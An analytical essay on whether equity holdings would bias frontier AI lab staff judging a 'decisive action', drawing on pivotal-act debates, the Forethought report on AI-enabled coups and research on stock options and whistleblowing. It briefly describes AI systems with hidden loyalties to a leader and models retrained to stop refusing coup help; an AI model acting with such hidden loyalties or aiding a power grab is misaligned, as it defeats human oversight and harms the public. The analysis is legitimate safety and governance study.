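# Employee equity in frontier AI labs and how staff would judge a decisive action

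## Who would carry out a decisive action, and what they own

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies pay their engineers and researchers partly in equity, meaning shares, options to buy shares, or other holdings whose value rises and falls with the company's. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined stake of its roughly 5,300 staff at $232 billion. People who work on AI risk have long discussed the possibility that such a company could one day take a step that changes the world. Its leaders would give the order, and its employees would have to carry it out. The question is whether employees who own part of the lab would judge that order well.

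To judge a decisive action well, an employee would have to weigh its effects on everyone and reach the same answer she would if she owned no shares. Money is only one of the things that could prevent this. The evidence is hard to interpret mainly because loyalty to colleagues, belief in the company's mission, fear of a less careful rival and the habit of doing one's job can all produce behavior that looks, from outside, like people protecting their shares.

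### Decisive actions and pivotal acts

A decisive action is a step by one AI developer, or by a few people inside it, that changes the course of AI for everyone and is hard to reverse. A lab might halt its rivals by force or sabotage. It might use a large technical lead to gain power over markets or governments. Or it might halt its own model by ending a training run or withdrawing a system already in use. Halting its own model is decisive only if the lab is so far ahead, or so closely watched, that other labs change course in response, and if it cannot easily regain the lost ground.

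A decisive action is a wider version of an older idea, the pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known argument for it in June 2022. He reasoned that the chips that train AI are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so no developer can make the world safe just by declining to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at most tasks). He expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five more would be able to. A lab that built only weak, harmless systems would not stop those five. So while only one or a few labs have AGI, he argued, one of them has to use it to do something large enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal system. His usual example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He said he did not advocate this and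 used it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He also thought that no gentler substitute existed, because an AI strong enough to stop every other project is dangerous to run.

Writers in this tradition use "pivotal act" only for steps that turn out well. The neutral term "decisive action" better suits the question about staff, because an engineer who has just received an order does not know how it will turn out.

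Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, had answered the same line of thought in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), two months before Yudkowsky's list appeared. He wrote that he had heard it from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. But he rejected the conclusion that the first lab should shut the others down itself. He argued that long before AGI, a lab will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should have some means of disabling runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI developers preparing it.

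Much of Critch's case concerns the people a lab would have to hire if it planned to shut down its rivals. They would have to share, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expected such a group to find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions. He also expected its members to come to distrust each other. As the group grew and people came and went, the sense of "us" would weaken, and a new hire who voiced an ordinary outside opinion would look like someone who might defect from the plan. Once the group held a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or defend themselves. Critch added that departing staff would tell other labs about the plan, which would give people there reason to fear for their safety and to race harder.

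One reader replied under the post that supporters of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions of anything, and had not made a logical error. The reader added that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The two camps probably disagree mainly about whether institutions can be persuaded. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that the world could change direction through many acts by many people and institutions. He conceded that this would require more coordination, but argued that it might still be more practical and involve less extreme risks.

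Critch was predicting how a team would behave, and no lab had tested the prediction. At the time, he thought that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not hold the pivotal-act view at all. But his point about hiring matters for interpreting staff behaviour. The staff who receive the order would not be a random sample of engineers, because they chose to join the lab, it selected them, and colleagues who disliked its direction may have left years earlier. If they comply, their shares may have had little influence on that decision.

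### Why leaders need their staff

A chief executive cannot do any of this alone. The lab's central asset is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, so labs restrict access, and engineers are the people who hold it day to day. Training and running a large model also takes clusters of many thousands of chips. When parts fail and jobs crash, engineers have to restart the jobs, and they also decide which work gets the machines. The large labs have published safety policies under which they test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and someone has to run those tests, record the results and sign the conclusion.

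An order to halt rivals would require people in all of these positions to use the lab's model against other companies' property and lift the safeguards that stop it from doing such work. Leaders who wanted to use the lab's lead to gain power might need engineers to keep a strong model running for a few insiders and to keep quiet about it. Staff can therefore act as a check on their leaders, because both plans fail if enough of the right people refuse.

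By contrast, a handful of people can halt the lab's own model by stopping a training run. Leaders hardly need the rest of the staff to carry out that order, but they do need them to tolerate it. Staff can block a cautious step like this as well as a reckless one, because those who object can petition, appeal to investors, or take what they know to a competitor that has not stopped.

A lab's formal structure only partly shows who would carry out a decisive action. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic stated that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects most of its directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees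 have no authority over daily management, the board supervises the executives, and executives and staff decide how to build, train and deploy Claude, the company's model.

Anthropic created a special class of stock for its employees, Class E, which carries no economic rights and votes only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story, had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the full text that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is an unusual amount of formal influence for a workforce. Class E pays nothing, so it gives holders no reason to favour a higher stock price, although they usually own ordinary equity as well. Shareholders need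 time to organise a vote, but an engineer can start a job on a cluster in minutes, so in a crisis employees can check a decision more effectively by refusing to do the work than by voting.

### Automation weakens the check

Employees' ability to refuse restrains a lab's leaders only as long as the work needs people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always depended on many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. AI that can do those people's jobs removes this dependence. The report warns of AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader, AI systems with loyalties that their makers have hidden, and a small group keeping the most powerful capabilities to itself. All three could arise inside a lab. A leader with many AI systems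 doing research would have to persuade fewer humans, and fewer humans would know enough to object.

In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. That share better indicates who is in charge of a project than the amount of code Claude writes.

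Counts of AI-written code show that leaders need less human labour for a given piece of work, but they exaggerate the change because much of an engineer's work is deciding what to build and checking that it runs. If output per engineer were all that mattered, a project that once took forty people might take five, and a leader who wanted it done quietly would have five people to convince. But code counts leave out permissions. A company can have AI write nearly all of its code and still require two human approvals before anyone copies the weights. Whether leaders also need less human consent depends on who holds the approvals, which a company can change with a memo.

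Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a trend Anthropic expects to continue. The endpoint is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, and added that this outcome is not inevitable. If it happens, each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement", a phrase quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

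On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. This plan supports the price of employees' shares, but it would also reduce the company's need for those employees.

Davidson and his co-authors proposed, among other remedies, that developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup. A model that reliably refused would restore some of the lost check. But the people who train the model can also train it to stop refusing, so this safeguard depends for now on some of the same employees.

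### One engineer's grant over four years

An equity grant is mostly a promise on the day an employee joins. Suppose an engineer joins a private lab and receives options on 4,800 shares and 4,800 restricted stock units. Each option gives her the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $10. If shares later sell for $60, the option is worth $50 to her, but if they fall below $10, she gains nothing by using it. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give her a share once she has met certain conditions. She pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value as long as the share does.

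She owns none of this on her first day. Her grant vests, or becomes hers, over four years, with a one-year cliff, the minimum period before anything vests. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets nothing. At twelve months a quarter of the grant vests at once, which is 1,200 options and 1,200 units, and after that 100 of each vest every month. By month 30 she has 3,000 of each. If she resigns then, she gives up the remaining 1,800 of each, and under many companies' terms she has only about three months to pay for her vested options or lose those too. Private companies also commonly attach a second condition to the units and deliver no shares until the company goes public or someone buys it.

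So after three years she may be rich on paper but have only her salary to spend. She can turn some of her equity into cash through a tender offer, in which a private company arranges for investors to buy equity from staff at a set price. If investors offer $60 a share in month 36 and the company lets each employee sell a fifth of her vested options, she can sell 720 of her 3,600. She pays $7,200 to turn them into shares, receives $43,200 and keeps $36,000 before tax. Instead of ordinary shares, OpenAI long granted profit participation units, which are a right to part of its future profits up to a cap.

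If the company lists in month 48, when the last of her grant vests, she still cannot sell all her shares. During a lock-up, a period after a stock market listing, insiders may sell only part of what they hold, or none of it. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes one such lock-up. On Anthropic's first trading day, directors (other than the founders), officers, and current and former employees and consultants could together sell up to 315 million shares. More insiders' shares are released in stages over the year from 15 December. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on a Wednesday and closed that Friday at $88.30. An engineer with 1,000 shares still under lock-up could not have sold them as their value fell from $111,500 to $88,300 over those three trading days.

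At Anthropic, a great deal of money can depend on such terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counted about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, or $43.9 million for the average employee at the offer price. That average overstates what a typical employee could keep, because it leaves out taxes and the price staff must pay to exercise their options, which make up nearly two thirds of the pool. A few very large early grants can also pull an average far above what most people hold. Still, even a tenth of that average, about $4.4 million, would be more than most engineers elsewhere earn in a career.

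### Four choices and two effects

An employee who is ordered to help with a decisive action can take part, refuse, speak or leave. Taking part includes keeping her part of the system running despite doubts. If she refuses, she declines the task but stays in her job, and her manager may then move or dismiss her. She can speak inside the company, to a manager or the board, or outside it, to a regulator or the press. If she leaves, the project loses her skills, but she loses her access and her say in internal discussions. She may also combine these responses, for example by arguing for months, then resigning, then going to a newspaper.

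Equity can affect all four choices in two ways. One is the price effect, the change in an employee's wealth when a decision moves the company's value. It applies to everyone who holds equity, whatever part they played in the decision. If a lab halts its own model and its value drops, the engineer who stopped the training run loses money, and so do the colleague who argued against stopping and someone who resigned the year before and kept her shares. If a lab uses its lead to gain power and its value rises sharply, all three gain. The price effect therefore gives staff a reason to like or dislike the decision itself.

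The forfeiture effect is the wealth an employee loses by refusing, speaking out or leaving. It depends on what she does and on the terms of her grant, and it can occur even if the company's value doesn't change. Unvested equity is the clearest case, because she loses it when she leaves. Some companies have written contracts that also put vested equity at risk. The forfeiture effect can keep her working there even when she is sure the action is a bad idea, whereas the price effect influences her judgment of the action itself.

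The risks of forfeiture and of a fall in the company's value also depend differently on how many employees refuse. An engineer who refuses alone forfeits equity but will rarely affect the value of a large company. If half the staff refuse together, each has less to fear from forfeiture because the company can hardly dismiss them all. But a walkout on that scale could sharply reduce the company's value, and with it the savings of everyone who took part.

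## What research on other companies had found about employees who hold stock

Ordinary companies paid their staff in shares and options for decades before AI labs did. Most research on the practice is about effort, fraud and forecasts, because companies and courts keep records of those. None of these companies faced anything like a decisive action, but their employees felt both the price effect and the forfeiture effect.

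### Why companies give stock to ordinary staff

The usual explanation for giving stock options to all employees is that owners work harder. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) compares this with two alternatives. The first is sorting, in which a company that pays in options attracts people who already expect it to do well. The second is retention, since unvested options tend to gain value in the same booms in which rivals offer staff more money. Oyer and Schaefer modeled all three explanations and checked whether the size of actual grants was plausible under each. They also compared companies that grant options widely with companies that do not. They rejected the effort explanation and found the data consistent with sorting and retention.

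Stock gives an employee little financial reason to work harder when her stake in the company is small. An employee with $200,000 of stock in a company worth $20 billion owns a thousandth of one percent of it. If her extra effort adds $1 million to the company's value, her own shares gain $10. In a 2001 draft that used data on grants to middle managers, Oyer and Schaefer found trivial incentive effects below the highest executive levels at any firm with about ten or more workers. But these calculations leave out pressure from colleagues, who also own shares and may resent someone who doesn't work hard.

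Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting and Firm Performance*, found results consistent with such pressure. Successful companies may be more generous with options, so a direct comparison would not show whether options improve performance. Hochberg and Lindsey instead used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the variation in option grants that comes from outside the firm, in this case from the labour market in which it hires. Firms whose ordinary staff had stronger incentives from their options later performed better. The effect appeared mainly in firms with fewer employees, firms with good growth prospects, and firms that gave options to most of their staff. According to *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, a summary from the employee-ownership association NCEO, return on assets rose at companies with broad grants and fell at companies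 with narrow ones. The instrumental-variables method works only if local hiring conditions affect profits through options alone, which is a strong assumption because a tight labour market also pushes up wages.

However, *Optional extra?* (Amble, 2010) reported on another study from 2010, which found that options improved company performance when executives held them but found no similar effect for other employees. The researchers looked at repricings, in which a company lowers the exercise price of options that have become worthless. Companies usually reprice after their stock has fallen, so the result may not hold for firms that are growing fast.

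Sorting and retention probably matter more than effort to how staff would judge a decisive action. If Oyer and Schaefer are right, a lab that pays heavily in equity attracts people who expect it to succeed and then makes it expensive for them to leave. Outsiders may therefore blame employees' shares for optimism that they had before they joined.

### Silence about fraud

An employee with $200,000 of stock in a large company has a much stronger reason to protect the share price than to try to raise it. Few employees can raise a large company's value by working harder, but one who knows about a fraud can easily lower it by reporting what she knows. If she reveals that the company has falsified its accounts and the price drops by 40%, she loses $80,000.

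Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. According to the finance magazine CFO, their sample covered 784 shareholder actions involving 663 companies. While their misreporting was undiscovered, these companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at control firms. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller increase of 14%, presumably after adjusting for other differences between the firms. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

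In a published response, Sloan (2016) called this evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Nobody observed an employee keeping quiet about a known fraud because of her stock options. Companies that inflate their results may grant options because they are short of cash, or because their overpriced stock is a cheap way to pay people. But the study could also understate the effect, because its sample contains only companies that were sued and so misses any where options kept staff silent and the fraud never came out.

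Later work gives the idea some support. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) studied the milder practice of making profits look better than they are. When ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more of this by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, but not through accounting estimates. Cash shortages and overpriced stock did not explain the pattern, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, added that monitors seem to watch financial reports more carefully when staff receive large grants. A 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, cited in *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*,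 found that unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, exposed under 7%.

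Money helped explain which employees came forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The government pays many medical bills, so health-care workers often qualify for this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if a payment can outweigh the risks of speaking up.

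In an early version of the study, 82% of the cases with an identified employee whistleblower involved someone who said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties (Fulcrum Inquiry, 2007). That figure comes from the whistleblowers' own accounts in a few dozen cases at most. According to ProMarket, friends and colleagues also often shun whistleblowers, who may struggle to find another job. Even employees without shares would have good reason to fear this, so silence at a company that pays in stock could come from fear of retaliation. Several employees at each company had known at least part of what was happening, and most of them never appear in the data.

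### Belief in the company

An employee may also keep quiet because she thinks nothing is wrong. Shlomo Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, studied how employees of large US companies invested their retirement savings. Employees put about 10% of the contributions they controlled into company stock where it had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% where it had done best. The larger allocations did not predict better returns afterwards, so these employees appear to have assumed that past success would continue, rather than acted on inside knowledge.

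Part of this could be habit. NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003) describes research in which employees put much less into company stock when their plan offered more alternatives, which fitted a simple rule of dividing the money equally among the options. That rule can explain how much company stock people hold, but it doesn't easily explain why they buy more after a good decade. In *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2004) followed 94,191 savers and confirmed that high past returns led them to put more new money into company stock. But the same savers tended to move money they had already invested out of it, as if taking profits, which people with blind faith in their employer would not do.

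When savers buy company stock because they already believe in the company, their optimism is little evidence of whether owning stock causes belief. An experiment can separate the two effects. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites one by Mayraz (2011), who assigned people to be buyers or sellers at some future price and paid them for accurate forecasts. Their forecasts still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or low price.

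The closest evidence from a technology company comes from Google. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets in which Google employees bet on whether the company would meet its goals, such as meeting a launch date or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. A contract paid one unit if the goal was met and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.70 implied a 70% chance. All employees could trade, using artificial money that was converted into raffle tickets. According to a 2013 draft of the paper, the prizes totaled $10,000 a quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader.

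Prices were fairly accurate overall but too optimistic about outcomes that were good for Google. When Google's shares rose by 2%, roughly one standard deviation of their daily moves, contracts on the company's success traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher. This difference disappeared within two days. Good news about a project would affect prices for longer, so mood is the likelier cause.

Traders who worked on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, though they may have wanted to please their managers. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new hires were also optimistic, while long-serving engineers at headquarters were less so and made more profit. Experienced traders bet against the optimistic bias, which had disappeared by the end of the period. Owning stock did not stop staff from betting against their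 employer. An executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" after staff correctly predicted that Google would keep failing to fill a senior post.

A later paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, matched Google's daily share price between 2004 and 2008 with surveys, work logs and about 270,000 job interviews. On days when the stock rose, employees were more satisfied, and engineers stopped work about two and a half minutes earlier. Employees also judged more harshly. A one-standard-deviation rise reduced an engineering candidate's chance of passing an interview round by about 0.8 percentage points, and they rated new ideas lower.

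Employees with larger grants reacted more strongly on several of these measures, including satisfaction. Google did not assign grants at random, so employees who received more stock may already have been more excitable. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that employees with larger grants did not react more to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test did not show them to be less emotionally stable. These results make an effect of ownership more likely but do not prove it. The effects were small and lasted only a day or two.

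### How denial can spread through a group

Bénabou's *Groupthink* contains a mathematical model of how a whole organisation can ignore bad news that everyone has seen. In the model, each member of a group chooses whether to work on a shared project. Her eventual payoff is:

payoff = θ × [α × her own work + (1 − α) × her colleagues' average work]

An employee either works (1) or doesn't (0), and if she works, she loses an amount c. With probability q, the news about the project is good and its value, θ, is high (θH). Otherwise the news is bad and θ is low (θL). The share 1 − α measures how much her outcome depends on what her colleagues do. While she waits, she also feels hope or dread equal to her expected payoff multiplied by a weight s.

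When an employee gets bad news about a project, she can accept it and stop working, or explain it away. Denial gives her hope in the meantime, but she then spends effort on a failing project. If she habitually explains bad news away, she knows this about herself and trusts her own optimism less.

Suppose good news has a 90% chance, θH is 1, θL is −1, α is 0.2, c is 0.1 and s is 0.25, and the news turns out to be bad. If her colleagues face it, they stop working, and she gets 0 by stopping too. If she alone denies it, she loses 0.1 from her effort and 0.2 from her own misguided work, and gains 0.25 from hope, for a total of −0.05. She therefore does better by facing the truth.

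Now suppose her colleagues deny the news and carry on. She loses 0.8 from their work whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also feels 0.2 of dread, for a total of −1.00. If she joins them, she loses 0.1 to effort and a full 1.0 to the project, but she can hope. Since she would have felt optimistic after either kind of news, she falls back on the original odds and expects a payoff of 0.8, which is worth 0.2 to her while she waits. Her total is −0.90, so denial is now the better choice.

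| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the news | 0 | −1.00 |
| She denies it | −0.05 | −0.90 |

With these numbers a group of realists stays realistic and a group in denial stays in denial, although everyone is worse off in denial. For some values of s, both outcomes are stable if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right side, 0.8 in the example, is the harm her colleagues' denial does to her. It has to exceed the left side, 0.2, which reflects the ordinary appeal of believing the project is good. Bénabou's central point is that denial is contagious only when it hurts other people. If the project is still worth doing after bad news, her colleagues' optimism helps her and makes the news easier to face.

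Denial becomes more likely the more people's fates depend on one another and the harder it is for them to leave. Shares create this dependence, but so do careers and reputations. Bénabou also shows that denial tends to spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while their own mistakes do the manager little harm, so they tend to adopt the manager's attitude to bad news. Once people have committed themselves, a colleague who repeats the warning only makes them feel worse, and they may refuse to listen. An organisation therefore does better to protect dissenters before there is any bad news.

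The real cases Bénabou cites fit his model but do not confirm it. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never moved their money out. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day. Inertia or ignorance could explain much of this. Better evidence comes from a study of the US housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues (2012). Mid-level managers who packaged mortgages were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what their firms were telling investors. Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study had yet tested motivated belief across a whole firm or market. He also left herding out of the model to show that denial can spread without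 it, so the model cannot be used to measure how much denial and herding each contribute in a real company.

### What carries over to an AI lab

At the companies that misreported, employees' silence protected the share price. In a decisive action, the effect on the share price could tempt engineers to doubt the evidence of danger before a halt, or to trust their leaders too readily before a grab for power. The experiments on motivated belief suggest that both temptations are real. They don't measure how strong either would be for someone with millions of dollars at stake, and we can't reasonably extrapolate that from a 2% rise in Google's shares.

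The whistleblowing research applies less well to a decisive action. Accounting fraud is illegal, and employees who report it can go to a regulator and sometimes collect a reward. A decisive action might be legal, and reasonable colleagues might think it right. Employees would still fear dismissal, and contracts could add to that fear, as OpenAI's exit agreements did by putting vested equity at risk.

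Bénabou's model gives mixed predictions about AI researchers. A skilled researcher can find another job easily, and she can sell her shares once her company has listed and her lock-up has ended. Both should make denial less contagious. But if she thinks a decisive action could go badly wrong for everyone, resigning would not protect her from it. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming and other problems that no individual can escape or do much to change. An employee who cannot escape the outcome may find it easier to agree with her colleagues if they are determined to go ahead.

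Google's traders learned every quarter which of their bets had been wrong, and their optimism faded as they gained experience. Lab staff would lack this advantage, because those who carry out a decisive action will probably do so only once, and perhaps within a few hours.

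## OpenAI moves from salaries to profit shares, 2015 to mid-2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and therefore no shares to give its staff. By 2023, its engineers received roughly two thirds of their pay as a right to a share of future profits. OpenAI made the change to compete for researchers and to pay for computers. Its founders knew before they opened the lab that equity could give researchers a conflict of interest.

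### Hiring without shares

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Elon Musk in May 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticized OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes an email in which he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world. He wanted the researchers to earn what they might at a successful startup. In June he added that they could receive stock in Y Combinator, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". An employee paid this way would lose almost nothing on her stock if the lab halted its own model, so the price effect would nearly disappear. Musk objected that combining a nonprofit with Y Combinator stock would muddy people's incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a separate nonprofit alongside it.

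OpenAI at first used a version of Altman's idea. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk in a February 2016 email that the founding team received salaries of $275,000 and 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. New recruits were offered $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in cash or in stock of Y Combinator or SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The founding salaries had been $100,000 lower until Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers. Google was paying one candidate $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year.

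OpenAI paid its most famous recruits far more. Citing a tax filing, Metz (2018) reported in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* that Ilya Sutskever, the lab's top researcher, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus. That year OpenAI had 52 employees and spent over $7 million of its $11 million budget on pay and benefits. Sutskever told Metz that he and others had turned down offers several times larger. They cared about something besides money, although a job at a prominent new lab could also have raised their future earnings.

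Some of them soon left. Ian Goodfellow, who had made more than $800,000 in 2016, went back to Google after 11 months, and Pieter Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company. Better pay could explain these departures, but so could research opportunities elsewhere or the wish to run a company.

Altman also rewarded people from his own holdings. At a trial in May 2026, he testified that he had given early employees equity interests worth "a multiple" of the $3.75 million he donated to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that in 2017 he gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages his wealth. These gifts gave recipients little financial reason to want a more valuable OpenAI, but may have made them feel indebted to Altman.

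### The first negotiation over equity

OpenAI needed more money for hardware than for pay. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that its hardware spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024).

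That summer Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever negotiated over a for-profit company and who would own it. Musk wanted a majority of the equity and initial control of the company. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to the other two that this plan could leave Musk with absolute power over AGI. They admitted they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not pressed the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

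Few people have described the pull of equity as directly as Sutskever and Brockman, who believed that shares they did not yet own had affected their judgment about who should control AGI. However, they also wrote that they had kept quiet for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They still raised the objection before signing, and Musk ended the talks within the hour.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman had written in his journal that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers used the entry to argue that Brockman had put himself before the mission. It shows that he was thinking about becoming rich, but he still joined Sutskever in challenging a deal that would have given him equity.

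The wider staff also had some influence in this period. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a digital currency, and that he wanted everyone's support before going ahead. OpenAI dropped the plan, but Musk had also opposed it by the end of the month, so it is unclear how much the staff's objections mattered.

### Two promises in the Charter

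In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter (attached to the lab's testimony to Congress, Clark 2018). OpenAI promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that might keep AGI from benefiting everyone. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

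Keeping the second promise could be a decisive action, because a leading lab would give up its own attempt and use its staff and computers to help another lab. In 2018, employees might have lost their jobs or their place in history as a result. Once they held a share of OpenAI's future profits, they could also lose most of their wealth.

Suppose an engineer's stake will be worth $10 million if OpenAI builds AGI first and nothing if it doesn't. A rival has a 60% chance of building it first, and OpenAI has a 30% chance. If OpenAI keeps competing, her stake is worth $3 million on average. If it stops and helps the rival, she gets nothing unless the two labs agree to share the proceeds. OpenAI left such terms to case-by-case agreements, so a good agreement could remove much of the conflict between her financial interest and helping the rival.

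The wording gave staff a lot of room to disagree about whether the rival was careful enough, whether it shared OpenAI's values and how close it was to success. An engineer with $3 million at stake might be too quick to judge the rival reckless. But a colleague with no stake could reach the same conclusion because the rival really was reckless, and an outsider couldn't tell which of them was biased. According to the commentary *Their principles*, OpenAI left this promise out of the new principles it published in 2026.

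### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company that would raise money from investors and employ most of its staff, then about 100 people. The original nonprofit would control it. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI wrote that it needed billions of dollars for computing and talent, and that the new company would let it attract employees with "startup-like equity".

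OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In an example from TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after earning $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated caps with each partner and expected later investors to accept lower ones. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* noted that it was less clear to outsiders how this worked for individual employees. It also relayed reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI abandoned the cap in its 2025 restructuring, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes.

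OpenAI wrote stricter conflict rules for its board than for its employees. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission might conflict with the interests of investors or employees, including any decision to pay out profits.

OpenAI did not explain why it had no similar rule for staff, but there are two likely reasons. Directors cast the votes, and the directors of a nonprofit have a legal duty to its purpose. Giving employees stakes was also one of the main reasons for creating the company, so a ban would have defeated the point. As a result, directors with no money at stake could decide on a decisive action, while the employees who had to carry it out might lose a lot of money.

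OpenAI's employee paperwork began with a large purple box, and employees signed an agreement that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Such a clause makes it harder for an employee to sue if the board sacrifices her stake, but she would still care about losing it. Altman told Musk in an October 2022 text message that the board could also cancel all equity if safety required it. That power gave employees a strong financial interest in who sat on the board.

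### How a profit participation unit paid out

OpenAI gave employees their stake as profit participation units. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a company that held these units, set the usual four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff.

A holder could make money from vested units by receiving a share of any profits OpenAI distributed or by selling units in a tender offer. The contract warned that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. OpenAI's managing company decided when to hold a tender offer, who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price. Holders could not otherwise transfer units without the company's consent.

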